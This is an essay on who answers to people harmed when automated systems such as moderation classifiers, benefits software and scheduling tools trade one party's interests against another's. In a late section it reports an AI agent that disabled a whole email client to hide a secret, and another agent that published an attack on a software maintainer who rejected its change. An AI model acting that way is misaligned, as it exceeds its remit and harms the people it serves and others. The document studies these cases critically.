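# Who answers to the losing side when an automated system settles a conflict of interests

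## How a system picks a loser, and what it means to answer for that

Automated arbitration is the use of software to settle, case by case, conflicts between parties who cannot all get what they want. The term here does not refer to the legal procedure called arbitration. On a social media platform, the person who wrote a post wants it to stay up and the person who reported it wants it gone. In a benefits office, the claimant wants the payment and the treasury wants to pay only people who qualify. In a shop that uses scheduling software, the worker wants steady hours and the employer wants staffing to match the number of customers.

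Every output the software produces, whether a removal, a refusal or a rota, sets back somebody's interest. That party is the losing side, whether or not the output was right. For example, a claimant who does not qualify is still on the losing side when the system turns them down.

Human moderators, caseworkers and shift managers picked losers long before software did. A manager who assigns the Christmas shifts has to work alongside the people who got them, and those people know whom to ask about the decision. When a program sets the rota, it is less clear who, if anyone, has to explain it, reconsider it or pay compensation for it. The obvious candidates are the deployer, which uses the system to make decisions about people, and the vendor, which builds, supplies or runs the system for the deployer. Meta, for example, is both, because it builds the moderation systems it uses on Facebook and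 Instagram.

### A worked example

Many of these systems use a number to determine who loses, without any rule about who should. A moderation classifier, a program trained to sort posts, scores each post on how likely it is to break the platform's rules, and the platform removes every post that scores above a threshold. The threshold is one kind of trade-off setting, a term that also covers any weight, objective or rule that fixes how much one party gives up for another's benefit. In scheduling software, the setting might be the weight on labour costs relative to stable hours.

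In this invented example, a platform receives reports about 10,000 different posts, 1,000 of which break the rules. The platform can run the same classifier at a strict setting, which removes every post that scores above a fairly low threshold, or at a lenient one, which removes only those with a high score.

| Setting | Rule-breaking posts removed | Rule-breaking posts left up | Permitted posts removed | Permitted posts left up |
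|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 900 | 100 | 450 | 8,550 |
| Lenient | 700 | 300 | 90 | 8,910 |

Moving from lenient to strict removes 200 more rule-breaking posts and 360 more permitted ones, or 1.8 permitted posts for each additional rule-breaking post. Unless someone at the platform calculated that ratio, nobody adopted it as a policy. The written rules list what users may post, but not how many permitted posts the platform is willing to remove to catch one more rule-breaking post.

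With this classifier, the platform can't avoid choosing who loses. Removing nothing is also a setting, and it leaves all 1,000 rule-breaking posts up. Removing everything takes down 9,000 permitted ones. A better classifier would make fewer mistakes of both kinds, but as long as some permitted posts score higher than some forbidden ones, every cut-off has losers. This can happen without a bug, and the code is identical in both rows of the table.

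*When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) sets out a standard way to derive a threshold from a judgment about which mistake is worse. The paper applies it to whether a donated kidney should stay in the normal allocation sequence or be routed out of sequence, but the same method works for posts. Let a wrongful removal count as 1 unit of harm and a missed violation as β. If a post has probability p of breaking the rules, removing it has an expected harm of 1 − p, and leaving it up has an expected harm of βp. Removal is the less harmful option once p exceeds 1/(1 + β). So a platform that thinks a missed violation is half as bad as a wrongful removal should remove posts that are more than two-thirds likely to break the rules. One that thinks it nine times as bad should remove posts that are more than 10% likely to. The paper tries values of β from 0.1 to 9, but the right value can't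 be derived from the formula and depends on someone's view of the relative harm.

The formula can also be used in reverse to find what a setting implies about β. The strict setting is better than the lenient one only if 200 extra catches are worth more than 360 extra wrongful removals, which means β must be above 1.8. (The formula gives the same result: the two settings differ on 560 posts, of which 200, or 36%, break the rules, and 1/(1 + 1.8) is 36%.) A platform that runs the strict setting is acting as if a missed violation were more than 1.8 times as bad as a wrongful removal, whatever its staff believe.

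Some people do write the judgment down. *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions* (2026), a study of moderation on posts that mix languages, treats letting hate through as the more serious error, so it caps missed hate at 5% and wrongly flagged posts at 10%. Neither invented setting would meet these caps, since even the strict one misses 10% of violations. The researchers' system can also send a post to human review, and they choose the thresholds that meet both caps with the fewest reviews. Review eases the conflict but takes staff time, and the reviewer still has to decide for one side.

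More often, it seems, nobody states the judgment openly. According to *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (2026), practitioners in many settings choose a threshold on predictive performance alone, for instance by requiring the system to catch some minimum share of true cases. Suppose a manager at the invented platform asks for at least 90% of violations. The engineers see that lenient catches only 70%, so they pick strict. Everyone has done what their job required, but they may never have discussed the 360 permitted posts.

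Real platforms move this number in both directions. After the Hamas attacks of 7 October 2023, Meta lowered the confidence its software needed before removing violent or graphic content from Israel and Gaza. The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews selected Meta moderation decisions and whose rulings bind the company, said in its *Al-Shifa Hospital* decision that this made Meta less likely to miss violating posts and more likely to remove innocent ones. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta would instead require much higher confidence before removal, so it would catch less bad material but take down fewer innocent people's posts. "The reality is that this is a trade-off," he said, in the transcript published by Hendrix (2025), in *Mark Zuckerberg Announces Major Changes to Meta's Content Moderation Policies and Operations*.

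The losing side then shifted, at least roughly, from people whose posts were wrongly moderated to people targeted by abuse. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* covered Meta's first figures after the announcement. The company said its moderation mistakes had halved, while violent content, bullying and harassment rose on Facebook. Ynetnews, in *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold*, relayed a count in which comments containing violent threats against lawmakers rose from 1,800 to 7,600. These before-and-after numbers cannot isolate the effect of the threshold change, because Meta loosened several written rules at the same time and stopped scanning for less serious violations, relying on user reports instead.

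### What counts as answering

Organisations like to call themselves accountable, which makes the word's meaning unclear. The political scientist Mark Bovens (2010), in *Two Concepts of Accountability*, separates two uses of "accountability": people sometimes mean a virtue, a general willingness to behave openly and fairly, and sometimes a mechanism, an arrangement through which someone can call an actor to account afterwards. Standards for the virtue vary with the role, the country and the speaker's politics, but an outsider can check whether the mechanism exists in a given case.

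Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), an article about European Union institutions, defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a court, a parliament, an auditor or a journalist. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) applies this definition to machine learning and argues that people harmed through someone's faulty action, or their representatives, nearly always deserve a place in the forum.

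The last clause, about consequences, is the contested one. Some scholars think explanation and debate are enough, but Bovens requires at least the possibility of consequences, because otherwise the actor is only providing information. He deliberately says "consequences" rather than "sanctions", since ombudsmen in many countries obtain redress for people without being able to formally punish anyone, and a forum may have the power to block or amend a decision. The distinction matters to the losing side because someone whose rent depends on a benefit would usually prefer the payment to a fine on the agency.

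Accountability is different from moral responsibility, which concerns who deserves blame. Cooper and colleagues use the philosopher Joel Feinberg's account, in which a person is to blame for a harm when their faulty action caused it. A minister may have to answer to parliament for a clerk's mistake without deserving blame for it, while the clerk who does deserve blame may never have to answer to anyone. *Responsibility and Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* argues that formal accountability rules inside an organisation can bring moral benefits that everyday praise and blame cannot.

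Legal liability concerns who must compensate whom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* warns that people often confuse liability with responsibility and so overlook answerability. A company can pay to settle a lawsuit without explaining what it did. Transparency is not enough either. If a platform publishes its threshold on a website, anyone can read it, but no particular body has to examine it, and the platform does not have to reply to a user who asks why it chose that number. Bovens counts openness as only a precondition of accountability.

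For any actual case, the definition comes down to four questions:

1. Was the losing side told?
2. Who explained the choice?
3. Could anyone change it?
4. Did anyone bear a consequence?

Bovens's definition does not require that people be told of a decision, but they cannot demand an account of one they have never heard of. For the second question, either the system's output or the threshold for acting on it might need explaining. "Our system found that your post probably breaks the rule on graphic content" explains the output, but only the deployer's reasons for setting the threshold can explain why the platform removes posts at that level of probability. The third question divides in the same way, since a reviewer may be able to restore a post but have no power over the threshold.

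In November 2023, an Instagram user posted a video filmed after a strike had hit Gaza City's Al-Shifa Hospital or somewhere close to it. It showed dead and injured people, some of them children. Meta's software removed the video, then rejected the user's appeal because the classifier's confidence was high. According to the Oversight Board, no human looked at the post at either stage. The user then appealed to the Board. After the Board selected the case, Meta restored the video behind a warning screen and told the Board that the decision "involves competing values and trade-offs".

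So the losing side did know, and Meta did give an explanation, but it gave it to the Board, and only after two automatic refusals. The Board ruled publicly that the removal had been wrong, and the user got the video back. But on 11 December 2023, weeks after the video had gone back up, Meta had still not returned the lowered thresholds to their level before the attacks. The Board hears only a selected number of cases, and this user's was one of them.

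### Why losing a trade-off differs from suffering an error

Meta has published examples of both. Its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) disclosed that a bug had more than doubled wrongful removals for a very brief period in late 2025. This was a malfunction, and nobody, including Meta, wanted the result. A later report, Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), puts the precision of enforcement at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram. So roughly one enforcement action in eleven or twelve was a mistake made in ordinary operation, without a bug.

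The distinction is a bit awkward because each of those mistakes is also an error in the plain sense. The platform took down a permitted post. The user who says "you got this wrong" is correct, but so is the platform that replies "the system is performing as designed", since whoever chose the setting accepted errors at about that rate. In scheduling there may be no error at all. When the software cuts a worker's week into four short shifts, it is doing exactly what the employer asked for.

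The first practical difference is who complains. A malfunction tends to hurt people without helping anyone, so nobody lobbies to keep it, but a trade-off also has winners. The invented platform's strict setting removes 200 rule-breaking posts that would otherwise have stayed up, and the people who reported them have good reason to be satisfied. If the platform loosens the setting for the sake of the 360, those people become the losing side, so pressure to reconsider has to come from the current losers alone.

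The losers may not know there was a conflict. A user whose post is removed learns which rule the platform thinks it broke, but not that a different threshold would have spared the post, or that other people's reports made the chosen threshold attractive. Similarly, a worker sees the rota but not the one that a different weight would have produced.

Because these people stay silent, the platform's records undercount its mistakes. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026) proves that the number of successful appeals can never exceed the number of wrongful removals, provided that each counted appeal concerns a different post and that the platform judged its original decision wrong on the same evidence and by the same standard. The gap between the two numbers depends on how many people whose posts were wrongly removed never appealed, or appealed and lost. If 60 of the 450 users in the example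 win an appeal, the platform's records contain 60 mistakes. The same logic applies to violations that the platform corrects after a report. A low count of reversals is therefore weak evidence that a setting treats people well, and it is weakest where people do not realise that they have something to contest.

The choice of denominator can make the losing side look even smaller. Meta has also said that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the content people produced on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter of 2025. One in eleven removals could still have been wrong, because most content is never at risk of removal. The number of people affected could also be very large, since the total was hundreds of billions of items and 0.1% of one hundred billion is a hundred million. In the invented example, the strict setting's 450 wrongful removals are 5% of the permitted posts and a third of all removals.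 Both figures are accurate, but a user deciding how far to trust a removal notice needs the second.

The defence "it worked as designed" can also be true. Cooper and colleagues give the case of a skin cancer detector that its developers expect to be right 94% of the time. If it performs at that level in use, the developers can describe every misdiagnosis as expected. Cooper and colleagues note that software makers once called such failures bugs and treated them as a fact of nature, and they argue that statistical error now serves as a more plausible version of the same excuse. It is more plausible because it is partly right, since no classifier of this sort will be perfect. But strict and lenient settings both produce errors, and the user wants to know why the platform chose the one whose errors fell on people like him. "No system is perfect" doesn't answer him, because it would defend either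 setting equally well.

The legal scholar Evelyn Douek (2021), in *Governing Online Speech*, argues that platforms should state these value judgments openly, since they make them anyway. Doing so exposes the judgments to scrutiny, and acknowledging the losing interest can make the process look more legitimate even to the people who lose. However, weighing interests in context is less predictable than applying a fixed rule, an objection Douek acknowledges critics have raised. Douek also points out that platforms can do more than remove a post or leave it alone. They can label it, limit sharing or show it to fewer people. Meta eventually put a warning screen on the Al-Shifa video. Some conflicts are less stark than a single threshold makes them look, and a deployer that has never considered the intermediate options cannot honestly say that the losing side had to lose as much as it did.

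### Many hands

If a user asked who decided on 1.8 to 1 at the invented platform, the answer would be that nobody did, because the ratio resulted from several people's separate work. A policy team wrote the rules. Contractors labelled the posts used to train the classifier, and engineers trained it, perhaps starting from a model that another company had released. A manager asked for the system to catch 90% of violations, an analyst found the cut-off that achieved this, and an executive approved the launch.

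This is the problem of many hands, the difficulty of blaming any one person for an outcome to which many contributed. The political theorist Dennis Thompson gave it that name in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), which is about government. Cooper and colleagues find the problem at every stage of building a model, from framing the task and choosing the data to monitoring the finished system. They find it is worse when developers reuse components in ways the makers never foresaw, but they think tracing a harm back through those components is a technical challenge that people can address.

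Bovens lists four ways a forum can assign responsibility when many people contributed to an outcome. It can hold the organisation itself to account, regardless of who did what inside. It can hold the person at the top responsible. It can pick any member to answer for everyone, which he finds hard to reconcile with modern ideas of guilt except in small bodies such as cabinets. Or it can judge each individual by their own contribution. He considers this last approach morally the most adequate, but it needs exactly the information that is hard to get when so many people were involved.

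Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, thinks it is a mistake to hold only the organisation or only individuals responsible. Holding only the organisation responsible makes everyone inside it equally guilty or equally excused, while holding only individuals responsible makes their separate failings look trivial beside the damage. He rejects the excuse that someone else would have done the same, because everyone involved could use it, and then nobody would be responsible. He recommends that an organisation appoint particular people, independent and well informed, to watch for flaws in its set-up, so that next time it is clear who failed. At the invented platform, somebody's job would include knowing the 1.8 figure and defending it.

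Responsibility may also be fully accounted for but divided among several people. Braham and van Hees distinguish an outcome for which no one is responsible from one for which different people are responsible for different features. The manager could answer for the 90% target and the analyst for the cut-off. Writers on the subject disagree about whether these separate responsibilities add up to someone who can answer the user.

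One view is that automated decisions can leave a responsibility gap, in which harm has occurred but nobody meets the conditions for blame. Another is that the deployer is responsible all along and hides this by having a technology take the action, which forestalls demands for an account. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021) call this kind of wrong "agency laundering". A third view is that organisations, rather than software, decide whether anyone answers for a decision, because they build "accountability sinks", arrangements that stop complaints from reaching anyone able to change it.

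## The view that no one is left who can rightly be blamed

When the invented platform takes down a permitted post, everyone involved can offer the user a decent excuse. The engineers didn't know that the classifier would misread that post, and the manager who asked for 90% never saw the post. Matthias (2004) gave this situation its usual name in *The responsibility gap*, an article about machines that keep learning after they leave the factory. Matthias argues that such excuses can be good, and that when all of them are, nobody is left to blame.

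### Blame needs knowledge and control

On Matthias's account, a person deserves blame only if they know the relevant facts about what they are doing and can choose freely between alternatives in light of them. With ordinary machines, somebody usually meets both conditions. The manufacturer specifies what the machine will do, and the operator who switches it on takes responsibility for it as long as it behaves that way. If it does something else, responsibility returns to the manufacturer. For example, someone who burns down his house while using a candle properly has only himself to blame, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is at fault.

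Nobody can write that specification for a machine that changes its own rules in use. Matthias imagines an office-tower lift that learns from the traffic it carries. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting, at considerable cost. The manufacturer might be able to prove that the lift will eventually settle on the shortest overall waiting time. But it could not have predicted or prevented this wait, because the lift had altered its own parameters since installation. The wait can't be called a defect either, because errors are part of the design of a system that learns by trial and error.

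There have always been harms for which no one is to blame. If a technician on Earth loses a remotely driven Mars vehicle in a sandstorm, with signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, nobody blames the technician and society absorbs the loss. Matthias worries that learning machines will make such cases common. Society could refuse to use the machines, which he thinks unrealistic, or it could accept harms for which no one is responsible in the traditional sense.

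### Four gaps, and a more radical claim

Matthias's problem concerns blame, but the losing side may lack other things too. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) call his problem the culpability gap and add three others. In a moral accountability gap, people cannot explain their own conduct to one another, as when a doctor who relies on software cannot tell a patient the reasons for a diagnosis. In a public accountability gap, citizens cannot get an explanation from a public agency, for instance because discretion has passed to data analysts at a private contractor. An active responsibility gap arises before any harm, when the people who design or use a system are not aware, capable or motivated enough to prevent it.

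When software refuses a claimant a benefit, she could face all four. The analyst who chose the cut-off had no idea it would exclude her, the caseworker can't say why it did, the agency refers her to a vendor, and nobody at either organisation thought it was their job to check. Fixing one would leave the rest. If the vendor published a full explanation, she would understand the refusal, but there might still be nobody who deserved blame for it.

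Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think a culpability gap does practical damage. People who can always excuse themselves have less reason to take care, and victims are less likely to receive compensation. People may also turn their resentment on a scapegoat when it has no proper target. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci disagree with Matthias about the cause, arguing that bureaucracies and companies were producing culpability gaps long before machine learning, which adds participants and makes their work harder to understand.

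Longo (2026), in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a report on drone swarms in disaster response, describes a chain of excuses. Designers say they only built an early framework, and data scientists say they picked the best metrics. Quality assurance staff say the system met its requirements, managers say they took expert advice, lawmakers point to the certificate, and the operator says the system acted on its own. Each statement can be true, but together they leave the injured person with no one who accepts responsibility.

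Åke Elden, a research advisor at NLA University College in Oslo, argues more radically that under optimisation, where software adjusts its behaviour towards a numerical goal, responsibility never arises. A gap would mean that there was responsibility to assign but nobody who fitted it. In Elden's view, responsibility needs discreteness, authorship and publicness, and optimisation undermines all three. The argument is tempting in the case of the invented platform's ratio of 1.8 to 1, because nobody decided on it at any one moment, wrote it down or showed it to users.

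But real settings do not always meet Elden's conditions. When Meta lowered its confidence thresholds after 7 October 2023, it took a specific step at a known time, which the Oversight Board later described publicly. Elden's conditions fit a system that adjusts itself continuously much better than one whose operator changes a threshold. Heilbrunn (2026), in *Algorithmic governance and the diffusion of responsibility*, takes the milder position that such systems rearrange responsibility without eliminating it.

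### Nine conditions under which nobody can answer

In *No One to Blame*, Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) extend the argument from blame to accountability. They think most earlier work treats failures of accountability as problems that better standards or audits could fix. They look instead for arrangements in which nobody can be the one who answers, however hard the people in them try.

Their literature search returned 472 publications, and after screening and following up citations they analysed 15. They then went back to 27 interviews with AI professionals, collected for a broader project on accountability. Thirteen were with technical people, seven with lawyers and legal scholars, and seven with people who study or manage AI's social side. They drew up 20 themes in nine categories from this material and turned each theme into a diagnostic question.

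| Condition | What it means |
|---|---|
| Actor network dynamics | Responsibility spreads across teams, suppliers and chains of AI agents |
| Sanction incapacity | No one can sue, fine or jail the actor at the centre of the complaint |
| Regulatory gap | The rules are unclear, or the people building the system don't know them |
| Systemic ambiguity | Nobody can explain an output or trace it to a decision, a dataset or a person |
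| Moral incapacity | The actor cannot understand consequences or learn from them |
| Temporal rationalisation | The system outpaces human oversight, or changes until the original oversight no longer fits |
| Accountability displacement | People pass blame to others or to the AI, or hold formal responsibility without real authority |
| Ideological rationalisation | People describe AI as inevitable or too complex to govern, which lowers expectations |
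| Economic-driven prioritisation | Speed and profit come before accountability |

Several of these fit automated arbitration well. Actor network dynamics covers the common arrangement where one company supplies a model and another uses it to refuse people things. It also includes market power. One interviewee, a researcher on platform governance, pointed out that platforms decide what counts as breaking their own rules, and doubted how far self-imposed rules could hold the company to account. Accountability displacement includes what Nguyen and colleagues call nominal responsibility, where the person formally in charge lacks the authority to intervene. A reviewer who can restore a post but cannot change the threshold is partly in that position. In the interviews, though not in the 15 papers, practitioners were unaware of accountability standards that applied to them.

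The study cannot show how common any of this is. It searched for publications containing "unaccountable" and related words, so it was bound to find reasons for unaccountability. Its counts of coded passages measure how much support a theme has in the material, not how often the condition occurs.

"Regardless of effort" is also a weaker claim than it sounds, because Nguyen and colleagues mean effort made without changing the existing arrangement. They place the conditions on a scale, and for most of them, new rules, different incentives or a redesigned liability regime could in principle make accountability possible. Diffusion of responsibility within one organisation is easier still to fix, since the organisation can name someone to answer for the decision. Accountability is impossible in principle only at the far end of the scale, and their example there is that an AI system cannot experience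 punishment or remorse. That is a good reason not to hold the classifier accountable for the removal, but the platform still has directors who can be held responsible and money to pay compensation.

### Who could have prevented the outcome

Two papers in logic give a more exact test. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, start from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's formulation of the principle that people are responsible for what they did only if they could have done otherwise. On their strict reading of this principle, an agent is responsible for an outcome if it had a strategy that would have prevented the outcome no matter what the others did. A responsibility gap is a bad outcome for which no single agent is responsible, and diffusion is a bad outcome for which two or more agents are responsible.

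To illustrate diffusion, they borrow an example from the computer scientist Joseph Halpern in which two factories stand on a river and the fish die only if both pollute.

| | B pollutes | B doesn't pollute |
|---|---|---|
| A pollutes | Fish die | Fish live |
| A doesn't pollute | Fish live | Fish live |

If both factories pollute, both are responsible for the fish dying, because either could have guaranteed the fish's survival by refraining, whatever the other did. Having more culprits does not necessarily increase accountability because, as Jiang and Naumov warn, each factory can pollute and blame the other.

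A gap appears when the rule is reversed. In many US states, a prisoner on death row escapes execution only if the clemency board and the governor both support clemency. Suppose the board refuses and the prisoner later proves to have been innocent. The board could not have guaranteed his survival, because the governor might have refused, and the governor could not have overruled the board. On the strict definition neither is responsible, and having them decide in turn doesn't close the gap.

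In *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, Naumov and Tao (2025) determine whether a group can decide things together without diffusion of responsibility when the parties move one at a time and each knows every earlier move. They write win<sub>a</sub>(S) for the points in the process from which agent a can guarantee that the result falls in the set S. They find these points by working backwards from the end. A final point belongs to win<sub>a</sub>(S) if its result is in S. An earlier point where a moves belongs if at least one possible next point does, and one where someone else moves belongs only if every possible next point does. Agent a is responsible for a result Y if the process reached Y through a point from which a could have guaranteed a different result.

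"Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making" proves that any collective decision process without such diffusion is an "elected dictatorship", meaning that whatever route the decision takes, it reaches a point at which one agent alone can secure any of the possible results. With only two agents, one of them must have that power from the start.

The converse of the theorem is false. In Naumov and Tao's model of the US Constitution, Congress can secure either result on a bill, by rejecting it or by overriding a veto. Yet if the President vetoes a bill and Congress fails to override the veto, both are responsible for the bill's failure, because each could have made it law. The theorem also does not cover simultaneous votes. A majority vote on paper ballots avoids diffusion without a dictator, but with three or more voters it produces a gap, because no voter can guarantee a result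 alone.

Suppose a vendor, a deployer and a regulator together control a trade-off setting. The strict setting goes live only if the vendor offers it, the deployer switches it on and the regulator allows it. All three do so, and because any of them could have stopped it, all three are responsible, as with the factories. A year later, someone proposes loosening the setting, which also needs all three, and the vendor declines to build the new option. Nobody is responsible for the strict setting staying in place, because none of them could have guaranteed the change alone, so the losing side has no one to blame for it.

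If the deployer alone could choose among all the settings, it would be solely responsible, but the regulator would lose its veto. Many people would sensibly prefer to keep the veto, even if the parties then sometimes blame one another. Diffuse responsibility is in any case poor support for the view that no one is to blame, since it means that several parties could each have prevented the harm.

The gap supports this view better, but it depends on the word "guarantee", which sets a demanding standard. Jiang and Naumov mention another conception of responsibility, under which a board that refuses clemency is responsible because its refusal ensured the execution. By that standard, the vendor is responsible for blocking the change, and there is no gap. This second conception is probably closer to what someone on the losing side means by blame.

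### A conflict with no setting behind it

The case for a gap is stronger when an AI agent, a program that can plan and take actions over many steps, faces a conflict for which nobody set a trade-off. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran several such agents for two weeks on OpenClaw, an open-source framework that connects a language model to tools such as email and a computer's command line. Each agent had an owner, who configured it and controlled its permissions, but other people (“non-owners”) could also message it. Twenty researchers interacted with the agents and tried to make them fail.

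In one case, an agent faced a conflict that someone had framed as a matter of confidentiality. It had no tool for deleting emails, so it disabled its entire email client without properly checking that the sensitive information was gone. This was bad for both sides, because whoever needed the email lost it and whoever wanted the secret kept could not be sure it was safe.

As far as the published set-up shows, neither a manager nor anyone else had set a threshold for how much of one person's access the agent should give up to protect another's secret, and this particular answer would have been hard to foresee. Shapira and colleagues say that behaviour of this kind raises unresolved questions about who is responsible for the harm.

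Even so, people had made the choices that allowed it. The researchers placed no restrictions on which tools the agents could use and let them edit their own operating instructions. A deployer who lets an agent shut down an email account, but gives it no guidance about whose interests come first, has left the trade-off to the agent. It would be odd to say that the deployer had no control, though it may be unfair to blame them as one would blame someone who chose to disable the account. Because the researchers were looking for failures, the study shows that this can happen but gives little evidence of how often it does.

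Nguyen and colleagues applied their 20 questions to OpenClaw and detected 17 of the 20 conditions. They drew on an incident in which an agent published an attack on a volunteer maintainer of a widely used software library after the agent's proposed change to the library was rejected. For more than a week, nobody could identify the agent's operator. A victim in that position has nobody to question, whatever philosophers conclude about blame. But this problem came from the operator's anonymity, and identifying the operator would at least have given the victim someone to question.

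### Choosing a setting without foreseeing the output

Matthias's lift settles conflicts of interest, because passengers on different floors want the same cars. Nobody foresaw the executive's half-hour wait, but the manufacturer set the lift to minimise overall waiting time. If "overall" means the total, then making one person wait 1,800 seconds is justified whenever it saves 600 others four seconds each. A limit on any single wait would have required the lift to fetch him sooner and keep other people waiting slightly longer. The manufacturer chose an objective that allowed someone to wait that long, even though it did not choose who.

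On the invented platform, too, no one can say in advance which permitted posts the strict setting will remove, but an analyst who has tested the classifier can say that it will remove about 450 of them. Matthias's knowledge condition holds for the rate, though not for any single output, and the platform chose that rate when it picked strict over lenient.

Another of Matthias's examples supports this point, though he seems not to intend it. He describes a system for detecting lung cancer cells where no experienced pathologist is available. Its makers took much more care to avoid telling sick people they were healthy than to avoid telling healthy people they were sick. Matthias says the programmer "correctly" decided to shift errors towards the less dangerous kind, and therefore cannot justly be blamed when a healthy patient gets a false diagnosis. But this defence only makes sense if the programmer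 had a choice. If the patient asked why the system errs in this direction, the programmer could give a good answer, even if nobody deserves blame.

Many systems that settle conflicts of interest don't learn. A benefits program may compare a claimant's recorded income with a limit and refuse everyone above it. Matthias himself notes that people can inspect and correct the rules in traditional programs at any time, so his argument from unpredictability doesn't excuse the author of such a formula. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci would reply, correctly, that responsibility gaps can also arise around simple systems, but those gaps then come from the organisation using the formula.

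Defenders of this view have better replies, one of which is that the people who chose the setting may not have understood it. The manager at the invented platform asked for 90% of violations to be caught and never heard about the 360 extra wrongful removals. This excuses the manager only if there was no reasonable way to find out, but the analyst could have produced the figure in minutes.

A stronger reply is that the effect of a setting can change after launch. One of Nguyen and colleagues' interviewees asked whether a developer who set the initial parameters is still accountable after the model has spent six months learning from new data in use. If the model's scores change while the threshold stays the same, wrongful removals could rise from 450 to 700, an increase that whoever approved the launch did not approve. But the deployer can keep measuring, and letting the system go on learning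 without checking it is also the deployer's choice. Measuring takes skilled people and staff time, so the excuse has some force in a small agency that depends on its vendor. *Algorithmic Decision-Making, Delegation and the Modern Machinery of Government* suggests some possible ways to reduce that dependence, though it doesn't evaluate them. Laws could identify important design choices in public systems and keep them with officials, and in-house experts could scrutinise what private developers chose.

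The strongest reply concerns reasonable settings. Suppose the platform measured both kinds of error, consulted the people affected and chose a threshold it can defend. It will still remove some permitted posts and thereby wrong the users who posted them, but nobody is at fault, because the person who chose the threshold chose well. So the culpability gap can exist even when the trade-off is deliberate and fully documented.

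Even if no one can rightly be blamed, the losing side could still get an answer or a remedy. Matthias moves from the claim that nobody deserves blame to the claim that nobody can be liable, and he says he will mostly treat the two together. Yet he notes that taxation and insurance already spread the cost of accidents that were no one's fault. Nguyen and colleagues likewise mention making people liable regardless of fault, even where they think accountability cannot be achieved.

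Whether explanations can be separated from blame in the same way depends on what accountability is for. *Does Accountability Require Agency?* (Vierkant, 2026) distinguishes accountability that aims only at good consequences from accountability that must also help the agent who has to answer develop. On the first version, it makes sense to demand that a deployer account for an output nobody foresaw, because the demand gives the deployer a reason to check its settings. The second version requires more of whoever answers, but a company could plausibly meet it if its staff can learn from a complaint and move a threshold.

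## The view that the deployer is responsible and hides it

A deployer has an obvious motive to agree with Matthias, because if nobody can rightly be blamed for an output, the deployer never has to explain why it chose the system or the setting. Critics of this excuse think that responsibility usually stays with whoever chose and deployed the software, and that the apparent gap is often something the deployer arranged, or at least found convenient.

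### Four barriers to accountability

In 1996, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* that as computers took over more jobs, people would step forward less often to answer for harm, sometimes because they couldn't tell who was at fault and sometimes because they preferred not to. She described four barriers to accountability. In 2022, she and Cooper, Moss and Laufer examined how machine learning had affected these barriers and found that all four remained.

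| Barrier | The problem in 1996 | What machine learning adds |
|---|---|---|
| Many hands | Several teams and outside suppliers contribute to one product | Developers build on ready-made models that are themselves the work of many hands |
| "Bugs" | Programmers treat errors as a natural hazard of large systems | Misclassification counts as a normal feature of a statistical system |
| The computer as scapegoat | People blame the machine that took over a person's job | Talk of "intelligent" systems, error guarantees and randomness gives people more to blame |
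| Ownership without liability | Software licences protect the maker's property and disclaim responsibility for harm | Vendors cite trade secrecy to keep auditors out, and some blame the user for accidents |

The scapegoat barrier matters most here. Nissenbaum compared blaming a computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting, because the bullet helped cause the death but intended nothing. With machine learning, people can blame the mathematics as well as the machine. Cooper and colleagues give the example of Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, a tool that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. When journalists found racial bias in the scores, Northpointe replied that different mathematical definitions of fairness are incompatible, and pointed to one by which its tool looked unbiased. Even if the definitions conflict, someone had to choose one, and that choice helps determine which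 defendants lose out.

Developers can also switch between excuses. If a patient won't accept that a missed tumour was an expected error, they can call it a bug, or the other way round. They can also blame randomness. Changing the order in which a tumour-detection model sees its training examples can change how well it works, and developers often attribute the difference to chance, even though someone chose which version to release.

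People can change these barriers. Many computer scientists treated discriminatory outputs as something developers had to fix, when they could have dismissed them as another unavoidable bug. So what counts as unavoidable depends partly on what other people will accept.

Nissenbaum's list explains how responsibility gets lost, but it doesn't distinguish people who are honestly confused about who is responsible from people who are evading the question. A user who hears that "many teams were involved" can't tell from the list whether anyone has wronged him.

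### What agency laundering is

*Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, by Rubel, Castro and Pham, defines this kind of evasion, starting from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's story of a captain who gets drunk and wrecks her ship. She has role responsibility because keeping the ship safe is her job, and causal responsibility because any explanation of the wreck must mention her drinking. She also has capacity responsibility, provided that no illness drove her to drink and she could have known the relevant facts. Rubel and colleagues call someone with all three morally responsible, and they think such a person owes others an account of her reasons and intentions.

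Their main example is a university department chair who wants to abolish "phlogiston studies" (chemists once thought that burning materials released a substance called phlogiston). She has the authority to do it alone but wants to avoid a row with the phlogistologists. So she gives the decision to a committee whose members she knows will vote her way, and when the phlogistologists complain, she tells them that the committee decided.

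An agent launders its agency, on this definition, when all of the following are true:

1. The agent is morally responsible with respect to some domain.
2. It ensures that something else, such as a process, a person or another body, has some causal responsibility in that domain.
3. It ascribes "morally relevant qualities" to what that other thing does, such as neutrality or reliability, whether it says so or only implies it.
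4. By doing this, it obscures the scope of its own causal responsibility.
5. As a result, it fails to account adequately for events for which it is morally responsible.

The committee did decide, so the chair hasn't exactly lied. Her colleagues will now ask the committee for its reasons, and it will have some, but nobody will ask for hers. Rubel and colleagues think she deceived people by presenting the committee as neutral. They think the deeper wrong is that she stopped others from demanding an account they were entitled to, which would be wrong even if phlogiston studies deserved to go.

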